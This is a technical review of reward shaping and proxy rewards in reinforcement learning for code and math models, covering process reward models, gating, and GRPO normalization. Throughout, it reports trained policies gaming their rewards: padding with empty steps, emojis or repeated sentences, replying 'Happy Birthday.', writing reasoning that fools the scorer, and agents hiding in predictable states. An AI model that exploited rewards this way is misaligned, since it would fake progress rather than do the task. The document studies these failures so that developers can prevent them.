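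Bonuses that cancel over a whole attempt can still mislead a learner during it. In an example from *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The potential is the negative of the agent's distance from the goal, scaled so that the greatest distance is 1. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns about 0.12. Stepping into the lava earns 0.5, because the attempt ends and the potential rises from −0.5 to zero. The discounted bonuses add up to the same amount either way, but an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose the lava. The same could happen with a PRM whose scores run from −1 to +1. If the code so far scores −0.7, ending the program immediately earns a bonus of 0.7.

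*Length Value Model* (2026) names two conditions for the theorem to apply to language models. The bonus must use the same discount factor as the main reward, and the potential must stay fixed while the policy trains. Developers who keep retraining a PRM alongside the policy violate the second condition, although Grześ cites earlier work in which changing potentials are safe under mild conditions. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the potential form only as a guide to what makes a good step-by-step signal, and claims no guarantee.

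### Sum, average or change

Most projects with step scores don't use the full potential-based form, so how they combine the scores matters a lot. Suppose one failing program has 30 lines that each score 0.3, and another has 10 lines that each score 0.6. Both have a score of 0.5 before the first line.

| Rule | 30 lines at 0.3 | 10 lines at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 9 | 6 |
| Average score | 0.3 | 0.6 |
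| Sum of the changes, keeping the final score | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Sum of the changes, with the final score set to 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Summing the line scores favours the longer program even though every line in it scores worse. Averaging them favours the better-scoring program, as does rewarding the changes in score while keeping the final score. Setting the final score to zero gives both programs the same added reward, as the theorem requires.

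The most direct comparisons of such rules come from mathematics, where a step is a piece of written reasoning and the outcome reward depends on the final answer. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on the outcome reward alone. When they added the sum of the step scores to the outcome reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

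The model had learned to write many short steps that did nothing, some only a single word or an emoji. One such response received a total reward of about 146, while the reward for a correct answer was 5.

One remedy is to reward each step with its own score minus the next step's score, the reverse of the difference used in potential-based shaping. The second-to-last step gets its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the outcome reward covers it. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. From any of the first three steps onward, the remaining rewards add up to that step's own score, so adding later steps can't raise the total.

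With this rule, accuracy was 30.7%, almost the same as with the outcome reward alone. Another version subtracted a threshold from every score and capped the result at zero, so no step could earn a positive reward. It reached 30.3%, and the two rules together reached 31.4%. The rules prevented the collapse, but the step scores added less than one percentage point to the accuracy from the outcome reward alone.

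Averaging the step rewards removes the simplest reason to write more steps, but adding a step that scores above the average still raises it. Gao and colleagues took correct solutions and repeated the last sentence many times. With enough repetitions, the padded solution scored higher than the original even after they normalized for length. Extra comments raised the average in much the same way in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

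### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum. Their method, PURE, treats a solution as being only as good as its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and the steps after it get zero. In practice, PURE multiplies each score r by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

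weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ / T) / sum of exp(−rⱼ / T) over all steps

Here T is a small number, 0.1 in the experiments, that controls how much the lowest score dominates. Suppose four steps score 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3. The third step gets more than 99.8% of the weight, so the first three steps each have a return of about −0.4 and the fourth about zero. Adding more high-scoring steps can't make up for the bad one.

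These experiments also used math problems. With the usual sum, training collapsed at step 25, even when the reward included some correct answers. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With the minimum rule, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 49.3% using step scores alone, compared with the 48.3% it reached using only checks of the final answer. It also reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

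However, those figures come from each run's best checkpoint, and the run with step scores alone later failed too. At around training step 270, the reward from the step scores rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM gave these replies high scores because it reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows.

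A code model could exploit a line scorer in the same way. The line `def largest(items):` can still lead to a correct program, so it should get a high score under Dai and colleagues' definition. A response that stops after this line has no bad line to lower its minimum line score, but it would fail every test.

Cheng and colleagues prevented this collapse by providing the correct answers for a tenth of the training problems. Average accuracy rose to 53.3%, but nearly all of the gain over step scores alone came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Accuracy on the other four benchmarks averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.4% for step scores alone and 45.3% for answer checks alone. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a few reliable checks stabilize training than that mixing the two rewards makes a model much more accurate.

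### Rewarding progress

Scoring the code so far can reward a useless step, because the score stays high if the solution was already going well. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards each step by how much it changes the chance of success. A step that lowers the chance from 80% to 75% gets −0.05, and one that raises it from 20% to 40% gets +0.20.

The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Measuring progress with the policy itself adds no information, because a method that assigns credit step by step already estimates how each step changes the policy's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a different model, which they call the prover.

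A very strong prover can succeed after almost any step, so its success rate hardly distinguishes good steps from bad ones. A very weak prover is just as uninformative because it fails after nearly every step. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success, rather than by how much each step changed that chance, the trained policies only rephrased the question.

One way to get a suitable prover is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them works. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If a bad step lowers p from 10% to 5%, the chance with four attempts drops from 34% to 19%, which makes the mistake easier to detect. But if a bad step lowers p from 50% to 40%, 32 attempts almost always include a success either way, so the mistake is almost impossible to detect.

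In tests on math problems with models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding a reward for progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7%. Training with both rewards also needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy as training with the outcome reward alone. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, so a prover can be weaker than the policy it helps to train.

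Exact progress values would also cancel over a whole solution, leaving the final result minus the prover's chance of success at the start. Their sum, used as a single reward, would therefore only repeat the outcome. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with its own progress, so a good step can receive credit even in a solution that fails. However, the policy-invariance theorem doesn't cover this use, and a policy may learn to prefer steps that suit the prover better than they suit the policy.

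These experiments do not show that either this method or PURE helps code models. The algebra is the same for lines of code, but how much a rule helps depends on the scorer's mistakes, which may differ for code.

### Keeping every pass above every fail

Developers who want to reward some failing programs more than others can aim for a weaker guarantee than potential-based shaping. They can make sure that every program that passes earns more than every program that fails. The worst case is a passing program with the lowest possible proxy score and a failing one with the highest. The pass still wins if

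highest proxy score − lowest proxy score < reward for passing − reward for failing

PPOCoder's reward doesn't meet this condition, because the gap is 1.3 and the two similarity scores together range from 0 to 2. Multiplying both scores by 0.6 would reduce their combined range to 1.2 and satisfy the condition.

Dai and colleagues' reward gives every passing program more than every failing one, since a failing program gets at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975. This depends on dividing the sum of the line scores by the number of lines. If the reward still used the undivided sum, a failing program with five lines each scored at 0.9 would get 1.125, more than any passing program whose line scores added up to zero or less.

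Only one of Gao and colleagues' two remedies meets the condition. When the reward is based on differences between scores, the total proxy reward lies between 0 and 1 and a correct answer is worth 5, so correct solutions always score higher than wrong ones. The threshold rule sets no lower limit on the total proxy reward. With a threshold of 0.5, a correct solution with 30 steps scored at 0.3 each would lose 6 points and end up at −1, while a wrong one-step answer scored at 0.6 would get 0.

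*SHAPE* (2026), a method for training models to reason, aims for this weaker guarantee. It starts from potential-based shaping but applies a stronger discount to longer segments, so extra tokens must bring larger gains. This can change which correct solution scores best. The paper proves that correct solutions still receive more reward than incorrect ones regardless of length, so the policy can't benefit from short wrong answers.

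### When the average still favours failure

Ranking every pass above every fail protects comparisons between two finished programs. Training, however, favours whatever earns the most on average, and a strategy that sometimes passes can have a lower average than one that never does. The following illustration uses invented scores with Dai and colleagues' weights:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
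| Share of programs that pass | 10% | 0% |
| Average line score when passing | 0.5 | – |
| Average line score when failing | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reward for a pass | 1 + 0.025 × 0.5 = 1.0125 | – |
| Reward for a fail | 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125 | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 |
| Average reward | about −0.01 | 0.225 |

Strategy A could be a real attempt at a hard problem, usually with a mistake that the PRM detects. Strategy B could be tidy code that the PRM scores too highly. Each of A's passing programs earns far more reward than any of B's programs, but A fails nine times out of ten and loses a little reward each time. With these scores, A would have to pass about 31% of the time to match B.

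GRPO would have the same problem with these rewards. Suppose a group contains ten programs from strategy A, one of which passes, and six from strategy B. The passing program gets an advantage of about +3.2, each of A's nine failing programs gets −0.7, and each of B's programs gets +0.5. The advantages of A's programs add up to −3.0 and those of B's to +3.0, so any token choices that A's programs share and B's lack become less likely overall. If the reward came from test results alone, the sum would be positive for A and negative for B.

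The condition ensures that the program with the highest reward on a solvable problem is one that passes, so a policy with the highest possible average reward would pass every time. But training may not produce such a policy, because on a hard problem the policy may abandon strategy A before A passes often enough to earn the higher average reward.

Changing the weights moves the 31% threshold but can't remove it as long as some failing programs get more reward than others. A strategy that always produces the higher-reward failures will score better on average than one that sometimes passes but otherwise produces the lower-reward failures, if the second strategy passes rarely enough. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving all failing programs for a problem the same total reward, but GRPO then learns nothing when every attempt fails.

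## Weighting, gating and fading out the proxy

Giving failing programs a proxy reward lets the policy learn from problems it never solves, but it may also lead training to favour failures that score well. Developers manage this trade-off by deciding how much the proxy counts, for which programs and for how long.

The table compares six options, where s is the proxy score (from 0 to 1), w is its weight, and q is the share of tests a program passes.

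| Option | Reward for passing | Reward for failing | Learning signal when every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 1 + w · s | w · s | Proxy |
| Different weights | 1 + small w · s | larger w · s | Proxy |
| Soft gate | 1 + s | q · s | Proxy times share of tests passed |
| Hard gate | 1 + s | 0 | None |
| Early use, then withdrawal | 1 + w · s, later 1 | w · s, later 0 | Proxy at first, later none |
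| Critic only | 1 | 0 | Critic's estimates within each program |

A fixed weight is the simplest option, and Masud and colleagues found it to be the common one. But a weight large enough to guide failing programs may also distort the choice between working ones. Dai and colleagues therefore weighted line scores one-tenth as heavily for passing programs as for failing ones. Gating the proxy on test results makes it harder to exploit but removes some or all of its help on unsolved problems. Withdrawing the proxy limits how long the policy can exploit it but requires choosing the right time. Using the proxy only to initialize the critic leaves the reward unchanged but doesn't work with GRPO.

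### Why a small weight may not be small

Lowering the weight looks like the obvious way to keep a proxy under control. Under GRPO it often has no effect. Suppose that four programs all fail and have proxy scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is m = 0.5 and their standard deviation is σ = 0.22. With weight w, each advantage is

(w · s − w · m) / (w · σ) = (s − m) / σ

The weight cancels out. The table shows the four advantages at three weights, and what they would be if the last program passed and earned an extra reward of 1.

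| Weight | All four programs fail | The last program passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.88, −0.56, −0.24, +1.69 |
| 0.1 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.62, −0.58, −0.53, +1.73 |
| 0.01 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.57, +1.73 |

When one of the four programs passes, lowering the weight weakens the proxy as intended, and at 0.01 the proxy hardly distinguishes between the failing programs. When all four fail, the proxy has its full effect at any weight above zero. On a problem that the policy rarely solves, most groups contain no pass, so the proxy would determine most of the updates even at a weight of 0.01.

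The cancellation is exact only if nothing else in the reward differs between the failing programs. Implementations add a tiny constant, often around 0.000001, to the denominator, but this matters only when the weighted scores are almost identical.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested this on agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. Completing a task earned 10 points. The agent also predicted what it would observe next, and each step's reward was the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step, multiplied by a small weight. These changes largely cancel over an attempt, so at a weight of 0.1 they could change the attempt's total reward by at most 0.1.

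Without the prediction reward, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 49.5% of tasks. With it, success ended at 1% or lower at each of three weights between 0.01 and 0.1. The agents learned to stay in situations that were easy to predict, so their predictions became perfect. In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages were about as large at the lowest weight as at the highest.

The reward scored every successful attempt far above any failed one, however accurate the predictions in the failed attempt were. This didn't protect the training run, because GRPO rescaled the differences between failures.

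### A reward for reasoning, behind a gate

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), first posted in August 2025 as Posterior-GRPO, has the most detailed test of gating for code. Its proxy gives a single score to all the reasoning a model writes before its code, so the score doesn't show which step was wrong.

To train the scorer, a 32-billion-parameter model first wrote out its reasoning for a problem. It then wrote an improved version, for example by removing redundant steps or filling a logical gap, and a degraded version, for example by adding a factual error or leaving out a necessary step. This gives three kinds of pairs: improved and degraded, improved and original, and original and degraded. The scorer learns to give the better text of each pair the higher score by minimizing

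loss = −log σ(score of the better text − score of the worse text)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

Fan and colleagues also built a benchmark, LCB-RB, to check the scorer. Each of its 219 pairs contains one sound and one flawed reasoning text for a LiveCodeBench problem, and two of the researchers checked the texts by hand. The 7-billion-parameter scorer rated the sound text higher in 62.6% of pairs, compared with 53.8% for the same model before this training and 50% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo, a much larger general model, reached 63.7%. The sample is small, so the sampling error is about six points either way, but the scorer clearly makes many mistakes on the kind of text it has to judge.

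Sound reasoning is also a poor predictor of working code. In an earlier analysis of about 33,000 solutions, Fan and colleagues used a language model to rate the reasoning, and its ratings matched those of human reviewers in 91% of the cases they checked. Of the solutions with flawless reasoning, 27.2% passed the tests, compared with 23.3% of those with flawed reasoning. The difference is far too large to be chance in a sample this large, but the correlation is only about 0.04. On these figures, a reward for reasoning could not replace the tests.

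The gated reward therefore counts the reasoning score only if the program passes:

reward = format + test result + (reasoning score if the program passes all tests, otherwise 0)

The format and test terms are each 0 or 1, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. A correctly formatted program gets 1 if it fails the tests, whatever its reasoning score, and between 2 and 3 if it passes.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for 1,600 steps, without a KL penalty, and compared it with a version that received only the format and test rewards. The table gives pass@1 in percent, with LiveCodeBench split by difficulty:

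| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 83.5 | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 50.4 |
| GRPO with tests | 85.9 | 86.7 | 58.5 | 15.1 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| GRPO with tests and gated reasoning score | 90.9 | 87.0 | 68.3 | 20.8 | 9.7 | 58.5 |

The average covers nine scores, including four that the table leaves out. Some of the nine share problems. HumanEval and its extended version, for example, use the same problems with different numbers of tests. The LiveCodeBench percentages correspond to sets of 41 easy, 53 medium and 72 hard problems, so the model trained with the gated reward solved four more easy problems, three more medium ones and no additional hard ones.

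These numbers are small, but other experiments gave similar results. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 36.1% on LiveCodeBench after 400 training steps, compared with 32.5% for GRPO without the reasoning score. On three math benchmarks, another 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5%, compared with 48.0% without the reasoning score. The main code model also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than its counterpart, so its gain didn't come from longer reasoning.

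In one example, the task was to check whether a number is a perfect square. The model trained without the reasoning score did not handle negative numbers and failed the extended tests, while the model trained with it handled them from the start. The scorer ranked the two reasoning texts correctly, but it gave the sound one only 0.22, compared with 0.06 for the other.

### Adding the score directly

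To find out whether the gate mattered, Fan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 500 steps with two looser rewards. One added the reasoning score to every program's reward. The other used a soft gate, which multiplied the score by the share of tests passed.

Both did worse on LiveCodeBench than the hard gate throughout the comparison, and direct addition did worst. With direct addition, the average reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within the first 50 steps while performance stalled. With the hard gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate as performance improved. The policy evidently learned to write reasoning that the scorer overrated, which was much easier than writing programs that worked.

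Direct addition narrowly violates the condition that every pass must earn more than every fail. A failing program with a perfect reasoning score gets 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, the same as a passing program with a reasoning score of 0. The soft gate satisfies the condition, since a program that passes nine of ten tests gets at most 1.9, less than any passing program gets. The soft gate's weaker result suggests that, as in the household tasks, ranking passes above fails is not enough.

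A soft gate also brings back partial credit for programs that fail some tests. *COBALT* (2026), a method for writing code over several turns, originally rewarded each program by its pass rate. In preliminary runs, the models learned to keep producing partly correct programs, so *COBALT* switched to a reward with distinct levels and kept only a small continuous term, worth a tenth of any improvement over the best earlier attempt. A soft gate could encourage the same habit, because a partly correct program with highly rated reasoning can earn almost as much as a correct one.

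Fan and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether direct addition would have worked at a lower weight. The GRPO calculation gives a reason to doubt it, because any positive weight would have led to much the same updates on problems with no passing attempt.

### What a hard gate can't do

A hard gate distinguishes among correct programs and makes the proxy harder to exploit, but it does not fix sparse rewards, because it gives no reward when every program fails. The results on 72 hard LiveCodeBench problems are consistent with this. The 7-billion-parameter model solved seven with or without the gated score, and the 4-billion-parameter model solved nine with it and eight without it.

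The additional signal comes from groups with at least one pass, including all-pass groups. Ordinary GRPO gets no signal from a group where every program passes. With the gate, four passing programs with reasoning scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get the same advantages as the four failing programs in the earlier example, from −1.34 to +1.34. Fan and colleagues see this as a benefit, because the policy can keep improving its reasoning on problems it already solves.

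It also means that training discourages two correct programs. The scorer picks the wrong text in more than a third of difficult pairs, so some of these penalties will fall on sound reasoning. The policy can also still learn to write text that the scorer rates highly. The gate slows this down because the policy must write a working program to earn the score, but that requirement does little on easy problems.

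Developers can keep some signal for failing programs by combining a gated proxy with a graded test reward. Fan and colleagues tried this with StepCoder's graded test reward. After 400 steps, the model trained with the graded reward alone solved 40 of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems (24.1%), the one trained with the gated reasoning reward alone solved 42 (25.3%), and the one trained with both solved 45 (27.1%). The model trained with both did better on easy and medium problems but solved five hard ones, compared with six and seven for the other two.

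Another option is a gate that is easier to pass. Ouyang and colleagues gave their static-checking reward only to code that could be parsed, because the checker is unreliable on code with syntax errors. With this kind of gate, the reward can still distinguish between programs that fail every test. The gate stops the policy from getting a high style score with text that isn't valid code, but it doesn't protect against well-formed programs that do the wrong thing.

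*SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, rewards partial progress in failed attempts, which a hard gate would not do. It adds 0.1 for each tool call that succeeds and subtracts 0.1 for each that fails. In its example, four failed attempts get 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 instead of all getting 0, so the policy moves towards the attempts with more successful calls. These rewards contain real information about progress because they come from running the tools, but an agent could also raise them by making needless calls that are sure to succeed.

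### Changing the normalization

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so some researchers change that step instead of the reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how common algorithms treat the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO drops groups where it is zero.

Without the division, the four failing programs would have advantages of −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3 at a weight of 1, and a tenth of those values at a weight of 0.1, so the weight would again affect the size of the advantages. Leaving out the division also prevents an unreliable score with a narrow range from dominating a group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving it out improved results when the reward was a noisy learned score, and made little difference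 when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

In Wang's household tasks, this change alone raised success from 1.0% to 51.6%. But an agent trained with the same normalization and no prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the proxy no longer hurt performance but didn't improve it either.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and for the required output format. Averaged over five runs, the model produced the right format 76.3% of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO, and never when trained without the division. Its accuracy at calling tools fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%.

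The two results are compatible because leaving out the division weakens whichever reward varies less. This is desirable for a proxy meant to have little influence, but not for a second goal that the model has to meet. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to +3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division the format reward probably had too little influence.

### Normalizing each reward separately

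Liu and colleagues instead compute an advantage for each reward separately, multiply it by its weight and then add the results. In the group of four failing programs, every test advantage is 0. The proxy advantages still range from −1.34 to +1.34, but a weight of 0.1 now reduces them to −0.13 to +0.13. A final step rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which preserves the proportions between groups. But if every program in the batch failed, this step would cancel the weight again.

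For the tool-calling model, separate normalization raised accuracy to 32.8% and correct formatting to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 24,000 coding problems. One pair of runs rewarded the share of tests passed and added a reward for short responses, behind a hard gate. Another pair also rewarded any program that ran without an error, whether or not its output was right. The averages over four benchmarks are:

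| Rewards | Normalization | Tests passed | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and gated length | Together | 60.9% | 21.0% |
| Tests and gated length | Separate | 63.4% | 19.6% |
| Tests, gated length and no errors | Together | 61.9% | 14.2% |
| Tests, gated length and no errors | Separate | 62.0% | 12.8% |

Normalizing the rewards separately raised the share of tests passed by 2.5 points when there were two rewards, but made almost no difference when there were three. With the reward for running without errors, far fewer programs crashed or failed to compile. But with separate normalization, adding this reward lowered the share of tests passed on all four benchmarks. Many programs that no longer crashed must have given wrong answers instead.

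Separate normalization also has a weakness, which is that it exaggerates small differences between proxy scores. It stretches the scores to a standard range before applying the weight, so scores that range from 0.50 to 0.51 count as much as scores that range from 0 to 1. In Wang's experiment, a version of this method prevented the collapse but reached only 31.2% success, compared with 49.5% without a proxy.

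Discarding groups in which every attempt fails worked somewhat better there, at 39.6%. Developers need to base this filter on the test results rather than the total reward, because DAPO's rule would keep all-fail groups in which a proxy makes the rewards differ. Like a hard gate, discarding these groups also gives up the signal the proxy was meant to provide.

Wang ran most of these versions only once, so differences of a few points could be chance. The experiments also involved agents and a prediction reward, not code. The arithmetic applies directly to code, but how badly a run goes depends on how easily the policy can raise the proxy without making progress.

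### Weights compared with gates

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on math problems, aiming for correct answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping a response short is much easier than solving a competition problem. The model earned nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps, and its accuracy dropped at first.

Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The hard gate, which rewarded short responses only if the answer was correct, largely prevented the early drop in accuracy.

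The gate's effect on final accuracy depended on the normalization. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 68.3% on five math benchmarks both with and without the gate. With separate normalization, the gate raised the average from 68.9% to 70.3%. In both cases, more responses exceeded the length limit with the gate, as expected when correctness comes first.

### Using the proxy early

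A proxy may help most early in training, when the policy rarely solves anything, and do the most harm later, once the policy has learned to exploit it. The early peak in the Verilog experiment fits this pattern. Removing the proxy at the right time could keep the early gain.

Wang again provides the clearest test of timing. The 4-billion-parameter agent improved for about 25 steps before the prediction reward began to harm it. When the weight fell to zero within this early period, training didn't collapse and the final success rate was 40.1%. With a slower schedule, performance began to fall at around step 57, when the weight had dropped only from 0.1 to about 0.07, and the agent never recovered. Performance didn't improve during roughly 30 final steps with almost no proxy, or when the division was left out after the collapse.

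Even when the proxy was removed at the right time, the agent finished below the 49.5% reached by the agent that never had one, so removing it avoided the damage but produced no gain. Timing the removal also required knowing when the damage would start. The larger 8-billion-parameter model peaked slightly earlier, and the smallest never had a clear period of improvement.

Under GRPO, lowering the proxy's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 changes nothing in groups where every attempt fails and only the proxy differs, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. On these problems, the proxy keeps its full effect until its weight reaches zero, even on a gradual schedule. Leaving out the division would make the fading gradual, as would applying the proxy to fewer and fewer problems as training goes on.

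### Keeping tests primary

In their January 2026 survey, Masud and colleagues advise keeping tests primary and using proxies only as shaping. They warn against weighted sums in which a high proxy score can make up for failed tests, and recommend gating, calibrating or filtering the proxy by test results instead. If running tests is resource-intensive, as with whole repositories, they suggest using tests selectively as a gate. The survey contains no experiments, so the strength of its advice depends on the studies behind it.

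The direct comparison of gates and the collapse of Wang's agents both support the warning about weighted sums. The line scores of Dai and colleagues support using proxies as shaping, since most of their gains came while the tests were still the main source of reward. *FLARE* (2026) also supports this use. It trained coding agents on a pass-or-fail result, with and without added scores from a learned reward model. The two runs had the same starting model, data and number of attempts, and the added scores raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks. *FLARE* combined the step scores into one reward per attempt, so the gain can't have come from assigning credit to individual steps.

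Other results give less support for making tests the main reward. Ouyang and colleagues got better scores from static checking alone than from tests alone when the training problems were hard, and their mixed rewards helped or hurt depending on the model and the difficulty. SWE-RL improved repository repairs without running any tests during training. In both cases the tests provided little or no usable signal for the policy to learn from. The advice applies best to problems the policy already solves some of the time.

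The label "shaping" is also too loose to guarantee that a proxy is safe. Masud and colleagues cite PPOCoder as an example of keeping tests primary and adding similarity as shaping, yet its two similarity scores can outweigh the difference between passing and failing. Elsewhere they call the same fixed sum fragile, because a proxy that always gives a score can dominate test results that rarely change. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues gave unit tests seven times the weight of any other component, which makes the tests primary in a more meaningful sense. But they used PPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within each problem's group. GRPO does, so the same weights would not keep the tests primary on problems where every attempt fails.

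Masud and colleagues also ask developers to put the rewards on a common scale before combining them and to report how sensitive the results are to the weights. Both are sensible, but under GRPO, testing several weights can be misleading. Wang's agents collapsed at all three weights, and a developer who saw similar results across a tenfold range might conclude that the proxy's weight didn't matter. Repeating the test without the division, and once with the weight at zero, would show whether the proxy caused the collapse.

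## Checking a proxy before training and watching for drift

Wang's household agents collapsed before the results showed that their prediction reward was harmful. Developers can catch some bad proxies before training by sampling programs from the starting policy, running the tests on them, and comparing the results with the proxy's scores.

### Ranking and calibration

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score ranks passing programs above failing ones. It is the share of passing-failing pairs in which the passing program has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two programs pass, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three fail, with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Only one of the six pairs, 0.6 against 0.7, is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

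A proxy is well calibrated if its scores match pass rates, so that about 70% of the programs it scores at 0.7 pass. Calibration only makes sense for scores meant as probabilities, which similarity scores are not. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), developers sort programs into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the pass rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of programs. For example, if ten programs score 0.9 and six of them pass, the gap is 0.3. If ten others score 0.3 and two pass, the gap is 0.1, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.20.

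Halving every proxy score leaves the AUC unchanged but can ruin the calibration. Under GRPO, halving also leaves the advantages unchanged if the proxy is the only reward. Calibration matters more when the proxy is added to test results, or when it overrates one kind of program and not another.

Developers should compute the AUC separately for each problem and then average it. Suppose the policy generates ten programs for an easy problem and ten for a hard one, and eight of the easy problem's programs pass but only two of the hard one's do. A proxy that scores every program for the easy problem 0.8 and every program for the hard one 0.2 has an AUC of 0.80 over all twenty programs and an ECE of zero. But because programs for the same problem all get the same score, the AUC within each problem is 0.5 and the proxy would provide no training signal for GRPO. The pooled correlations for CodeBLEU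 have the same weakness.

If every program fails a problem, there are no pairs of passing and failing programs to rank, although the proxy matters most on such problems. Adding programs from a stronger model would provide a few passes for comparison.

### Why picking the best attempt is a weak test

A common way to judge a reward model is best-of-k, in which the system samples k attempts and submits the one the reward model scores highest. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that two reward models can do equally well on this test but behave very differently in training.

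The reward models take the full record of an agent's attempt to fix a repository issue, along with the finished patch, and output YES or NO for whether the attempt succeeded. Each attempt gets a single score, which is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

Two early versions, verifiers A and B, raised the share of solved issues by nearly the same amount (4.7% and 4.5%) when used to pick the best attempt. As a training reward, A led to steady improvement, while B made training unstable until the training collapsed. A's AUC was higher by 0.095, and its calibration error was about a third of B's.

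Best-of-k depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas training uses every score. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, two pass, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and two fail, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5. Best-of-four picks a working patch, but the AUC is only 0.5. GRPO would give the working patches advantages of +1.4 and −1.4 and the broken ones +0.2 and −0.2. It would discourage one working patch as strongly as it encouraged the other, so the update would not raise the pass rate.

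Shum and colleagues trained both verifiers on 20,000 attempts. A's training data came from several models and datasets, with two successes for every failure. B's had four failures for every success and came from a single dataset, with all attempts written by one model that was not among those being evaluated. B's collapse may therefore have come from poor ranking, poor calibration or a lack of training on the policy's own attempts.

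### What improves ranking and calibration

Shum and colleagues then varied the training data systematically. In one experiment they kept the amount of data fixed and changed the ratio of successes to failures. The table gives the results for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a large coding model, on SWE-bench Verified:

| Successes to failures | AUC | ECE | Issues solved with best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
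| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

A developer who looked only at best-of-32 would choose the 1:4 ratio, whose calibration error is about two and a half times that of the 2:1 ratio. Part of the calibration error probably comes from the share of failures in the training data. Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% of the issues with one attempt, so a reward model trained on eight failures for every success would tend to score attempts too low. GRPO would cancel an error that lowered all scores equally, so an ECE of 0.541 may be less harmful than it looks.

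Best-of-k improved little beyond 25,000 training examples, but calibration kept improving, and the scores of successful and failed attempts continued to separate. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.481 with 500 examples, about seven times as high as with 100,000.

Training the reward model on attempts from different models helped too. For Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a smaller model, a reward model trained only on Flash's own attempts had an AUC of 0.785 and an ECE of 0.148. Training only on another model's attempts gave an AUC of 0.778 and an ECE of 0.113, while training on both gave an AUC of 0.804 and an ECE of 0.033.

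A reward model's context length also matters for agents. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model could score only 12.5% of attempts, compared with 99.5% at 128,000 tokens. An attempt without a score can't be selected, even if it is correct.

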